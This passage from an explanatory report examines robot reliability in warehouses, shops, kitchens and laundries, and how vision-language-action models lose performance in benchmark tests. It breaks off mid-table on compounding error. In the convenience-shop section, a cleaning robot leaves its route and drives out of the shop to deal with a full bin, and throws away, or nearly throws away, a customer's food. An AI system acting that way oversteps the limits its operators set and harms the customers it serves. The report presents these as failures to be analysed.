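In 65% of the failed attempts in those two unconstrained trials, some of the contents stayed on top of the main product instead of dropping into the space beside it, so the box would not close flat. Sometimes the robot overlooked a small part hidden under the manual. In other cases it tried to push the contents down and failed, for example because the hook on the cable's plug caught on the manual. The robot grasped more than one bag at once in 23% of failed attempts, left the bag partly outside the box in 15%, and grasped it badly or not at all in 15%. Some attempts included more than one of these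 errors.

The percentages for each 30-bag trial fit 13 failures, which would mean a success rate of about 57%. They also fit 26 failures, but that seems unlikely because the team had required at least 70% success in easier conditions before moving on to harder ones.

Shaking the bag, as a human packer does, would prevent many of the most common failures, but it was one of the motions the team had to leave out. The engineers also attribute a large proportion of failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects. The wrist camera, for instance, was at an extreme angle to the box, and much of its view was blocked. More demonstrations alone might not have solved either problem.

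Larger sacks cause similar trouble for robots that use suction. In a customer story, Siemens, which supplied the software, describes a robot at AZO that lifts bags from a pallet. The bags lie folded or on top of each other, and a flap or crease can stop the suction cups from sealing. AZO's automation manager, Nick Heuten, said the robot soon reached an 80% success rate and later 95%, against a goal of 100%.

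### Fifty million boxes

Robots do far better when their designers restrict what they handle. Stretch, a mobile robot arm from Boston Dynamics, unloads boxes from lorry trailers and shipping containers with a suction gripper. Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes by December 2026 and were handling about 800,000 a week for companies including DHL, Gap and Maersk, according to Boston Dynamics figures reported in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026).

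Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads boxes from dark trailers. The boxes vary in size, weight and printing, and nobody programs their dimensions in advance. But the company's brochure, *Stretch* (2026), limits the robot to rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps, weighing up to 23 kg and measuring 15 to 91 cm on each side. Ordinary wear is acceptable. Every box goes onto the conveyor behind the robot, so Stretch doesn't have to find a particular product or fit it into a crowded bin.

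Because of these limits, an action that counts as a failure for one robot can be useful for another. Vulcan Pick has to avoid taking two products at once because only one belongs to the order. Stretch, however, can work faster by lifting several boxes together and spacing them out on the conveyor.

The most disruptive event in a trailer is probably an avalanche, when a wall of boxes collapses as the robot pulls one out. In Boston Dynamics' *Impact Your Inbound*, a webinar from around 2023, the company's engineers said this happens to its robot Stretch about as often as to people. They programmed Stretch to find the fallen boxes and pick them up, after warehouse managers told them that needing someone to watch the robot full-time would hurt the business case. The way the boxes fall is unpredictable, but picking them up relies on Stretch's existing ability to lift boxes.

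The total of 50 million doesn't show how often people had to help. The company said in the webinar that most of its production sites averaged interventions on 0.1% to 0.4% of boxes. At the 600 to 800 boxes an hour given in the 2026 brochure, that would be between one intervention every 100 minutes and three an hour. Amazon's stowing robot dropped or damaged something in about 4% of attempts, but that rate isn't directly comparable because it doesn't measure interventions.

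The intervention rate is more than three years old, and the company may have improved it since. At that rate, the fleet would need help between 800 and 3,200 times a week. Boston Dynamics could give a current figure fairly easily, because the brochure advertises software that tracks dropped boxes and shows customers how conditions in the trailer affect speed.

The total also doesn't show what share of their time the robots spend unloading. At the advertised speed, unloading 800,000 boxes takes only 1,000 to 1,300 hours of work a week across all customers. Robots at so many companies might easily be available for longer than that and spend the rest of the time waiting for a trailer, an operator or a repair.

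Finally, boxes that Stretch never tries don't appear in the count as failures. Boston Dynamics said in the webinar that it was leaving aside the mixed parcels that postal services handle, which include soft plastic bags. It also kept people out of the robot's working area with fences or laser sensors, because Stretch could not yet tell a person from a falling box. Both decisions make sense commercially, but because of them Stretch's record is weak evidence of how a robot would cope with a wider range of objects or with people nearby.

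### Humanoid robots

Several companies hope to avoid such restrictions with *humanoid robots*, which have roughly human proportions and can use equipment designed for people. One such company, the British start-up Humanoid, tested a wheeled model called HMND 01 at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen for two weeks in January 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

The robot took plastic totes from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down where workers could collect them. Assembly Magazine reports that it met its targets of moving 60 totes an hour and working autonomously for more than 30 minutes without stopping, and that over 90% of its attempts to pick up and place a tote succeeded. Siemens adds that it operated for more than eight hours a day.

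Totes are much easier to handle than the products inside them. They are rigid, and the trial used only two sizes, so it tested few of the unusual items that trouble Amazon's robots. The robot did a job about as narrow as Stretch's, even if its body is general-purpose, and worked less than a tenth as fast. At 60 totes an hour, a 90% success rate would mean six failures an hour.

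## How do robots fare in kitchens, shops and laundries?

An egg in a hot pan keeps cooking while a robot tries again, whereas a tote that a robot drops in a factory can lie there until someone picks it up. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes a set of household challenges created by the roboticist Benjie Holson. To earn a silver medal in one of them, a humanoid robot has to fry an egg sunny-side up and put it on a plate.

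Even this short task includes most of the things that make kitchens hard for robots. Eggs vary in size and in how hard they must be tapped to crack. The egg keeps cooking while the robot works, so a slow robot can overcook it even if every movement is correct. Spilled oil makes the pan's handle slippery, so a grip that held a minute ago may fail. Someone may reach across the hob for the salt. Nobody can repair a broken yolk or a burnt edge, so retrying, which fixes many failed warehouse picks, helps only if there is another egg.

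According to the article's headline, robots beat Holson's test within months, but beating it once is much easier than doing so reliably. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on average only about 52% of the time at the tasks they attempted from the test. That result is still notable because the company collected less than nine hours of training data for most of the tasks.

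### Cooking and cleaning up

Rivière and Denain defined cooking as making a simple sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the peeling and chopping. The robot also had to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

By February 2026, different robots had made a peanut butter sandwich, an omelette and pan-cooked shrimp, but none had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised appliances such as the Thermomix. The most practical system was Zippy, a pair of robot arms. Professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, use it to cook meat on a hot plate. Zippy adapts to the type of ingredient in the pan and works at about 60% of human speed. In its demonstrations, people had peeled and cut all the ingredients beforehand.

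That division of labour removes much of the variety in the ingredients. Whole vegetables differ in shape and firmness and have bad spots that a cook cuts out, whereas the pieces in a tray of chopped onion are much alike. So Zippy's demonstrations are better evidence that a robot can manage heat than that it can manage raw ingredients. Rivière and Denain found the reliability of most cooking robots unclear, and no robot had learned a new recipe by building on skills it already had.

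Cleaning a kitchen should be easier, since dirty plates can be left for later, but no single robot had done the whole job. Figure, a humanoid robot company, showed its robot loading and emptying a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the machine. The robot handled only larger items, not forks and knives, and Figure had not shown it doing this in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots carried dirty dishes to the sink, scrubbed a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and put things away in cupboards. The company says some of this took place in homes that weren't in the training data, but it doesn't say this about scrubbing the pan. A robot from the company Sunday could handle cutlery, but at less than a quarter of human speed.

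Rivière and Denain suspect that a new home may be an easier test than familiar objects in a new state, such as the nearly full dishwasher that nobody had tried. A new home changes what the robot sees, but a bowl still goes in an empty rack in much the same way. In a nearly full dishwasher, the robot might have to move a pan before the bowl fits. Amazon's stowing robot had a similar problem with crowded bins. Dried food is also difficult because the robot has to check whether the plate is clean and scrub again if it isn't.

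Robots encounter more unusual events the longer they work in real buildings. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that a person had to steer them remotely in many edge cases.

By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose robots were also handling food for paying customers in Chinese convenience shops. One of them, Galbot's G1, has worked at a FamilyMart in Beijing since 17 April, serving sausages and cold drinks and making coffee, according to 金融时报's newspaper report *活力中国调研行｜“春晚机器人”入职便利店，这位“店小二”靠谱吗？* (2026). This is progress in serving food more than in cooking it. The sausage is already cooked when the robot reaches for it, so a second attempt makes the customer wait longer but doesn't ruin the food.

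### Six robots in a convenience shop

On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT put six of its G2 robots to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience shop that stayed open to customers, and streamed the whole shift live. The company calls the G2 a humanoid, but it has a torso and two arms on a wheeled base (Łysoń, 2026, *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*).

AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks and gave four of the six robots a passing grade. The results below come from Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). Most of the robots' errors were reported in 茶饮消息's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), a Chinese account published two weeks later.

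| Robot's job | Tasks completed | Reported problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | None | Passed |
| Fetching and packing products | 369 | Handed over a bottle too roughly | Passed |
| Making coffee | 147 | Failed to update an order's status at a busy time | Passed |
| Serving hot food and running the till | 126 | Tore a bun; dropped a corn cob | Passed |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 | Waited for instructions before filling gaps | Failed |
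| Clearing tables | 128 | Scrubbed at wood grain; mistook food for rubbish; left the shop | Failed |

Łysoń notes that greetings, which involve no handling of objects, make up almost 40% of the total. The other five robots completed 1,047 tasks, or about nine per robot per hour. The coffee robot made six cups an hour. These rates don't measure the robots' top speed, since few people buy coffee overnight. But a reporter who visited the shop for the business news site Jiemian found the robots well behind experienced staff in speed and in handling special cases (界面新闻's *在便利店“打工”的机器人还要接受更多现实考验* (2026)).

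AGIBOT also invited visitors to make the work harder. 紫牛新闻's *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？* (2026), a report from the first evening, describes several of their tricks:

- They asked for sugar-free cola, which stood beside almost identical bottles of the ordinary kind. The robot checked the spoken request against the camera image before it picked one.
- They mixed up the chewing gum on a shelf. The robot compared what it saw with where each product belonged, and put the packs back.
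- They stood in the aisle, then blocked it with a box. The robot stopped for the person and drove around both.

TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes another test, in which someone shook a container while a robot was trying to pick food out of it, but doesn't give the outcome. A robot also dropped a piece of sponge cake because it gripped with the wrong force, then adjusted its gripper and tried again, according to a Securities Times article on 东方财富网, *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026).

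These recoveries are encouraging, because a robot that replays a fixed sequence could not have managed them. However, misplaced stock and blocked aisles are among the first problems anyone preparing a robot for a shop would think of. The reports also don't give how many times visitors tried each trick, so a robot that passed once might fail at the next attempt.

### The full bin

An ordinary full bin caused more trouble than any of the visitors' tricks. During the night shift, the cleaning robot came across the bin, left its planned route and drove out of the shop.

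The accounts disagree about why. Gasgoo attributes the failure to poor positional stability, which suggests that the robot drifted off course. According to 茶饮消息, it went outside to look for another bin. Better navigation would correct drift, but it wouldn't help a robot that had found a sensible way to get rid of the rubbish and lacked only the rule, obvious to any shop worker, that it shouldn't leave the premises to do so.

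A worker would have pressed the rubbish down or changed the bag. The robot may not have been able to change the bag. As of February, Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could take a bag out of an indoor bin or tie it shut. If the robot couldn't change the bag, the best response was to stop and call someone.

The cleaning robot also mistook the grain of a wooden table for coffee stains and wiped it repeatedly, which wasted time but did no harm. More seriously, it mistook a customer's food for rubbish. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), an otherwise enthusiastic account, says the robot threw the food away, while 茶饮消息 says it nearly did. A system that checks only whether the table is clear would count throwing away a customer's lunch as a success.

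On the first evening, about 13 hours into the trial, 紫牛新闻 reported that the robots could distinguish a surface pattern from a spill and that the restocking robot filled empty shelves without a reminder. Later accounts describe failures at both tasks. The robots may have managed them only some of the time, or the early report may have repeated the company's claims about them. Either way, a few hours of good performance was poor evidence of how the robots performed over the whole shift.

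### What AGIBOT did not disclose

According to 新智元, the trial's judges assessed time on duty, the number of services completed, performance across four shifts and customer ratings. None of these directly measures how often people helped the robots. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AGIBOT's research centre, told reporters that the company also tracked first-attempt success, recovery time and how often a person took over. AGIBOT presumably has these figures, but Łysoń found no full, independently verified data on interventions, downtime or cost per task. TechSpot notes that the reports also leave out whether individual robots stopped for charging or maintenance.

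Human help was part of the system's design. One program, Genie Master, coordinated all six robots. According to 界面新闻, if a robot broke down or fell behind, the program had to check whether another had the right tool and skills and enough time, then either reassign the job or bring in a person. No human shop manager was present during the night shift, but engineers may have been nearby or watching remotely.

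The number of completed tasks doesn't show how often the robots needed help. If every robot had needed help once an hour, people would have stepped in 144 times, and AGIBOT could still have reported 1,730 completed tasks. AGIBOT would also have to report how many attempts failed for readers to calculate a success rate.

Ren was cautious about when such robots could work widely without supervision. He told Securities Times that they still had to handle many kinds of rare problems, adapt to new shops from small amounts of data, and be maintained at a reasonable cost.

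### Why one chain gave up

Hongqi, a large convenience chain in Sichuan, announced in March 2025 that it was developing a robot system to sell goods in shops without staff, and its share price soared. The company soon warned investors that the robot arm often failed to grasp products that were irregularly shaped or on crowded shelves. Changes in lighting also led the vision system to misjudge what a product was or where it was, according to 量子位's *老牌便利店机器人售货折戟* (2026). At the time of the warning, Hongqi had finished its laboratory tests and expected a prototype that May.

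The Securities Times article describes a well-known but unnamed chain whose robot was meant to sell goods at night. In summer, water condensed on the glass bottles of cold drinks, and the robot kept dropping and smashing them. The chain was probably Hongqi, since 量子位's headline also mentions dropped bottles. Wet bottles are common in shops that sell cold drinks, but a robot trained only on dry ones has no practice gripping them.

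Hongqi ended the project in July 2026, after 16 months. The company said the system had produced some results but was not ready for large-scale commercial use, according to its announcement, reproduced in 财经网's *红旗连锁：拟终止机器人无人售货系统研发* (2026). Hongqi also cited its strategy, the return on investment and the priority of its other projects. It planned to expand round-the-clock shops that staff supervise remotely.

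So unusual events explain only part of the outcome. The robot's errors made it less useful, but Hongqi also had remote supervision as a cheaper way to keep shops open at night. With remote supervision, customers presumably take their own bottles off the shelf, which is the hardest part of the robot's job. A better robot would have had to compete with remote supervision as well as with a shop assistant's wages.

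Galbot's G1 is expensive compared with shop wages. The basic version costs 699,000 yuan, 茶饮消息 reports, while the lowest advertised pay at FamilyMart in Beijing was 4,500 yuan a month. The robot's price equals about 155 months of that pay, or 13 years. If it could replace one worker on each of three daily shifts, its price would equal a little over four years of their combined pay, before counting maintenance and the people who help the robot. It would also have to keep up with the queue, and one customer at the Beijing shop waited a minute for a corn cob.

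Galbot has expanded faster where it controls the robots' surroundings. It has installed its robots in purpose-built sales kiosks at more than 200 sites in over 50 Chinese cities. In a kiosk, the company can decide how to arrange the goods on the shelf and keep customers out of the robot's way.

### Napkins, towels and jeans

AGIBOT's G2 has a far better record with uniform objects. In June 2026, G2 robots spent six days at a factory in Nanchang, taking tablet computers off a production line, placing them in test machines and sorting them by result. The accounts give different totals. 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) reports 17,625 operations with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about two failures. 茶饮消息 reports 64,828 operations with a success rate of 99.97%, which implies about 19. The robots did not have to find the tablets among other items or deal with food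 left on the machines.

Laundry allows a similar comparison, with evidence from paying customers. DYNA Robotics ran its DYNA-1 model for 24 hours, and the robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed. Rivière and Denain report that it succeeded 99.4% of the time and needed no interventions. That means about five bad folds, or one every five hours. By the rule of three, one day without an intervention is compatible with an average of one every eight hours, so it doesn't establish that the robot can run unattended for weeks.

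DYNA's commercial record is longer. At Monster Laundry, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. The other 1% comes to about 2,000 towels, or some 22 a day. A laundry can fold those again, whereas burning 22 dishes a day would be a serious problem for a restaurant.

The success rate doesn't carry over to a household's washing because a napkin is about the simplest piece of cloth to fold. It is flat, its four corners are alike, and it usually makes no difference which side faces up. Once the robot has found the corners, the same few movements will fold it. A T-shirt has a front, a back, a neck and two sleeves, and may come out of the dryer inside out. The legs of a pair of jeans can twist around each other. With a mixed basket, the robot has to work out what it is holding and how the item is crumpled, then straighten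 it, before it can start folding.

Physical Intelligence's robots successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. Shirts had to be buttoned in advance, and an inside-out T-shirt took about 20 times as long as it would take a person. At those success rates, about 15% of the items in a basket with equal numbers of T-shirts and jeans would be badly folded, compared with 0.6% of DYNA's napkins. The two companies use different robots and may judge folds differently, so not all of that gap is due to the clothes.

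Both companies have since moved towards more varied laundry. An improved DYNA model folds about 40 shirts an hour, in different fabrics and sizes, and has handled clothes that were new to it. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain give no success rate for either model. As of February, DYNA's commercial work was still limited to towels and napkins.

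## How far does performance fall in controlled tests?

Results from working robots are hard to compare because sites differ in so many ways. Controlled tests remove most of these differences. Researchers measure a policy's success rate under familiar conditions, then change one factor and measure it again. The factor might be the object, its position, the camera, the light or the wording of the instruction.

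Gao and colleagues, who devised the carrot and zucchini examples, ran tests of this kind on a real robot arm at a sink. The arm had to put a carrot or a knife on a plate, turn a pot upright, or put a plate in the sink. The researchers first recorded 10 or 50 demonstrations of each task at that sink, so that the unchanged tasks were in-distribution. They then tried 55 changes and gave each model five attempts at each one.

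To keep everything else constant, the researchers regularly compared the live camera image with images from the demonstrations and corrected any drift. They tested a lower sink by raising the robot's table, and a red one by recolouring the sink in the images that the policy received.

Researchers can learn little about any single change from five attempts. A robot that succeeds five times out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%. Averaging the results over several similar changes is more informative, but collecting enough results on real robots is slow, so most researchers use simulators.

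### LIBERO and its successors

Many simulated tests build on LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks from 2023. Several models now succeed in more than 90% of their attempts at these tasks. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, point out that LIBERO's training and test scenes are often nearly identical, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle anything new.

In 2025, two research groups modified LIBERO to check this. LIBERO-Plus has about 10,000 variations in layout, appearance, camera angle and wording. LIBERO-PRO includes changes that make a memorised movement wrong, such as swapping the positions of two objects.

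*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-PRO to test π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Both models did better when a change in wording or appearance left the correct movement the same than when a change required a different movement. When objects swapped places or the instruction specified a new goal, success rates fell by at least 42 percentage points.

The robots usually still moved coherently when this happened. In 381 further tests designed to expose the problem, π0.5 performed a familiar task, or a mixture of familiar tasks, in 69% of cases and moved incoherently in only 4%. This suggests *shortcut learning*, in which a policy relies on a cue that happened to work in training. Such failures are also harder to notice, since a robot that smoothly puts the wrong product in a box may not trigger an alarm.

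### Twelve models on new tasks

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on 270 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. All the models had been trained on LIBERO data. In-distribution tasks were new to the models but stayed within the range of objects, layouts and instructions in that data, while out-of-distribution tasks went beyond it. On average, the models succeeded 32.9% of the time on in-distribution tasks and 7.2% of the time on out-of-distribution tasks.

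One of the models, SimpleVLA-RL, has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored only 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE. It scored 12.3% on the in-distribution tasks, which differed only slightly from its training, so most of the drop was already present there.

π0.5 scored well above the averages, with 64.1% in-distribution and 45.5% out-of-distribution. The other 11 models averaged about 30% and 4%. π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) but beat five models with 7 to 9 billion, so size doesn't explain its lead. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its more varied training data may have helped.

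| Ability tested | All 12 models, in-distribution | All 12 models, out-of-distribution | π0.5, in-distribution | π0.5, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 45.0% | 8.3% | 71.3% | 49.1% |
| Understanding instructions | 33.2% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 42.7% |
| Using common knowledge | 40.5% | 7.9% | 67.8% | 46.4% |
| Judging positions and directions | 16.0% | 8.4% | 47.9% | 47.1% |
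| Choosing the right action | 34.7% | 8.4% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Combining several skills | 28.1% | 2.8% | 55.4% | 22.0% |

The models had difficulty judging positions even in-distribution. They struggled most with combining skills out-of-distribution, and nine of the 12 never succeeded at it. This matters in workplaces because resolving an unusual event often takes several steps, as with the full bin in the Shanghai shop.

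### Several changes at once

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much of its normal performance a model keeps when conditions change. A score of 100 means the change makes no difference, and zero means the model always fails.

The first tests changed one condition at a time and used the two best models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA. Changing the brightness had little effect, with average scores between 92 and 103. Making the target object 20% larger reduced the score to 68. At the worst settings, random errors in the arm's movements reduced it to 30, and starting the arm in an unfamiliar posture reduced it to 14.

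The researchers then looked for combinations that badly affected both models, and tried three of them on all 12.

| Combination | Average score, all 12 models | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement errors and an unfamiliar starting posture | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| Movement errors, a different object size, a shifted image and a different camera height | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| Eight changes, including background, light direction and a partly blocked image | 2.9 | 4.9 |

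The combinations cover one, two and three categories of change (what the robot sees, the spatial arrangement, and how the arm moves). The number of individual changes also rises, from two to four to eight, so it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from mixing categories.

π0.5 succeeded at 57% of attempts overall under normal conditions. If it lost the same proportion on every task, the three combinations would reduce that to about 25%, 10% and 3%. Doing well on one combination was also a poor guide to the others. X-VLA had the best score on the two-change combination, 52.4, but only 3.5 on the four-change one.

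### Training on the failures

Xiao and colleagues then tried to repair some of these weaknesses in π0.5. They selected scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every attempt, set some aside for testing, and recorded demonstrations of the rest and of variations on them.

Training π0.5 on about 5,200 demonstrations raised its success rate on the held-out new-task scenarios by 72.4 percentage points. Training on about 11,250 demonstrations raised its robustness score on the four-change combination by 31.8 points. A larger set of LIBERO-Plus demonstrations, which covered single changes, raised that score by only 10.9 points. This comparison favours the researchers' own data because those data contained the same four kinds of change as the test.

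These gains show that π0.5 was capable of many of the tasks it had failed. It had enough information from the cameras and enough control of the arm, but it lacked relevant training. Repetition of trained behaviour can't explain the gains, because the held-out scenarios shared no tasks or layouts with the training ones.

The evidence is much weaker for unusual events that nobody has identified, because the researchers knew what the models were bad at and recorded demonstrations to address those weaknesses. A company could do the same after its robots repeatedly failed at something, but that wouldn't help the first time they failed.

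The test of the 72.4-point gain also used only six held-out scenarios, or about one for each ability. Repeating each scenario many times makes its success rate more certain, but doesn't make the six scenarios representative of all new tasks. The researchers had also chosen scenarios where every model scored zero, so the results had little room to get worse. A company would need to check whether the extra training had made the robot worse at tasks it could already do, because the held-out scenarios can't show this.

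### The same average, different failures

A robot can start failing at different things while its success rate stays the same. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated kitchens with GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model.

The researchers considered 16 jobs but kept only the four that the model completed in at least 12 of 20 attempts with nothing changed: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Among the rejected jobs, the model loaded a dishwasher in 9 of 20 attempts, prepared coffee in 2 of 10 and never fetched toasted bread.

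The researchers created 20 starting scenes for each job. They ran the model in each scene once under normal conditions and 12 times with a change to the light, the camera, the robot's starting position or the image sharpness, for a total of 1,040 runs. The changed runs used the same objects in the same positions, and the same random numbers, as the normal run, so the researchers could compare outcomes scene by scene.

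| Change | Fall in success rate (percentage points) | Successes that became failures | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 0 | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Light dimmed to 60% | −2.5 (a rise) | 5 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 18.8 | 21 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Mild blur | 18.8 | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Robot's base moved, largest shift | 26.3 | 24 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
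| Strong blur | 73.8 | 59 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The smallest camera change left the success rate at 73.8% but altered eight of the 80 outcomes, because four new failures offset four new successes. A slight turn of the camera might, for instance, move the gripper a few millimetres to one side, which could make it miss one bowl and catch another that it would have missed.

An engineer who had watched the robot stack a particular set of bowls therefore couldn't be sure that it would succeed again after someone bumped the camera. However, the camera angle may not have caused the eight reversals, because different random numbers alone might have changed as many outcomes. The model was still fairly consistent, since two unrelated sets of 80 attempts at this success rate would differ in about 31 outcomes if all the scenes were equally hard.

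Averages across jobs can be misleading too. The largest shift in the robot's starting position reduced the success rate by 55 percentage points for rinsing the sink but by only five for soaking the pan.

The success rate also doesn't show how far the robot gets before it fails. Turning the camera by up to 6° and mildly blurring the images each reduced success by 18.8 percentage points. With the turned camera, 19% of the new failures happened before the robot completed the first step, compared with 36% for the blurred images. An early failure may be easier to fix, because a person can start again with an untouched pan instead of one left under a running tap.

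### Real robots and harder tasks

In Gao and colleagues' trials at the sink, three openly available VLAs performed poorly under most kinds of change. They usually did better when only the image differed, as with a new sink colour, than when the robot had to move differently. The exception was moving the camera, which caused serious problems. The models also handled reworded instructions poorly, although all three build on models trained on large amounts of text.

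Training on more varied robot data helped with some changes. When a change affected both the image and the required movement, a version of the model OpenVLA trained on one data set succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 48% for a version trained on a much larger collection from many robots. But the second version was not significantly better with a moved camera, an object of a different shape or an instruction such as "put the object that is in the sink on the plate".

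The full study includes more than 1,600 real-robot trials, including 390 in which two-armed robots did longer jobs such as folding a dress. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently did better than two other models, and it could follow instructions in another language, which the others almost completely failed to do. The weaknesses of the open models therefore don't apply equally to every VLA.

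Chen and colleagues also found a large drop on a real robot arm. After training on 400 ordinary demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 35 of 40 after training on 400 demonstrations chosen and paired so that the same instruction required different movements in different layouts.

Most of these tests change the conditions around a task. In *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also make the task itself progressively harder. For example, a robot that has learned to stack three blocks in order of size should be able to apply the same rule to five. They found that leading VLAs failed tests of this kind, even though the models had seemed to cope with changes such as extra objects on the table.

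In *RoboSPA* (2026), X-VLA's success rate at stacking blocks in order of length fell from 99% to 74%, 59%, 14% and finally zero as the difficulty rose over five levels. Its success rate at moving playing cards out of the way fell only from 97% to 83%. Testing only the easiest level would have made the two skills look almost equally reliable.

Newer methods reduce the decline but don't eliminate it. *StellaVLA* (2026) trains models on the easiest of three levels of task difficulty and tests them on all three. π0.5 succeeded 69% of the time at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 26% at the hardest. StellaVLA, which receives one demonstration of each new task, succeeded 84%, 62% and 43% of the time. On the longest tasks, every model's success rate was close to zero at the two harder levels.

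Macaluso and colleagues think larger models and more data won't solve this problem. In *VLA-GAUGE*, π0.5 gained 32.4 points at combining skills after fine-tuning, which suggests that the right data can help somewhat. But that was less than half its gain at judging positions, and both figures come from very few scenarios.

### How much do these tests say about real work?

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, so it may not reflect how real robots perform. To check this, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs. The results matched closely overall and for each of the five kinds of change they checked. Yang and colleagues also found that four models ranked in the same order in their simulator as in a separate set of real-robot tests, but a random ranking of four models would match one time in 24.

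These checks make it unlikely that the declines are caused only by simulation. However, they apply to particular simulators, and *VLA-GAUGE* includes no comparison with real robots. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator uses rigid objects and doesn't capture the difficulties of cloth, cables and bags. It would be a poor test for the Siemens packing robot, which handles soft bags.

The size of the decline in the best models of late 2026 is uncertain, because these tests leave out some newer models. Many of the 12 models in *VLA-GAUGE* are small or date from 2025, and the low average mostly reflects models that a company would have little reason to choose. π0.5's 45.5% is a better guide to what a good VLA can do on unfamiliar tasks, but Physical Intelligence has since released π0.7, which neither *VLA-GAUGE* nor *RoboLab* includes. Gao and colleagues' real-robot trials also used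 models from 2025 or earlier. However, at least one newer model, GR00T N1.7, had the same difficulty with swapped objects as π0.5.

Some of the tests are also harsher than ordinary work. Xiao and colleagues chose combinations of changes because they caused large declines, and few workplaces would change eight things at once. Their most damaging starting posture was 475° from normal, presumably summed over several joints. They also stopped each attempt after 1.1 times the number of steps a person needed, so a slow robot could fail a task it would eventually have finished.

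Yang and colleagues tried milder changes on two easy tasks, one of which was putting a banana in a bowl. π0.5 did well under most of the changes.

| Change | π0.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Different lighting | 90–100% |
| Different background | 85% |
| Objects moved by up to 20 cm | 95% |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% |

However, the same model succeeded 28% of the time on *RoboLab*'s 120 new tasks, and 15.3% of the time with vaguer instructions. It did much worse on new tasks than on easy tasks that had been moderately changed.

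Even the good results are far below the 99.9% that Nomagic's chief executive considers necessary in a warehouse. The tests also leave out many events that cause trouble at work, such as a torn suction cup, a wet bottle or a customer reaching for the same product as the robot.

The relative size of the effects is probably more reliable than the success rates. Sedlacek and colleagues ranked 15 kinds of change by how much each affected three models. An unfamiliar object had the largest effect, followed by a new position for a familiar one, while lighting and image blur had the smallest. Gao and colleagues' real-robot results also suggest that changes to the required movement are usually harder for robots to handle than changes to appearance. But the ranking depends on how large each change is, as the strong blur in *RoboCasa-Shift* shows, and on the robot. Lighting, for example, was a problem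 for Hongqi's shop robot.

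## Why does a trained robot fail when conditions change?

When a person steers a robot arm to stack bowls, the recording shows each bowl landing squarely on the one below. A policy that copies the recording might release a bowl a few millimetres to one side, leaving it tilted. The demonstrator never had to stack anything on a tilted bowl, so the training data contain no example of the right next movement. If the policy gets that movement wrong, the stack looks even less like the demonstrations, and another error becomes more likely. Researchers call this *compounding error*. A moved camera or an unfamiliar object makes the first error more likely.

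### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the penalty from compounding errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step when it is in situations the demonstrator also reached. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as εT². One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can affect.

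If the policy has learned to recover, the extra cost can grow in proportion to T instead. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as uεT. The error rate ε is measured in the situations the policy reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes, and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if an expert took over straight afterwards. In their training method, DAgger, an expert provides the right action for the situations the policy reaches.

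For example, suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of slipping at each step of a 25-second, 500-step task. If it corrects every slip immediately, it spends an average of 0.5 steps off course per attempt. If it can't correct any, it stays off course from the first slip until the end, and the average rises to about 107 steps. That average is the sum, over all 500 steps, of the chance that the policy has slipped by step t, which is 1 − 0.999ᵗ.

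| What happens after a slip | Average steps off course in 500 | Average steps off course in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
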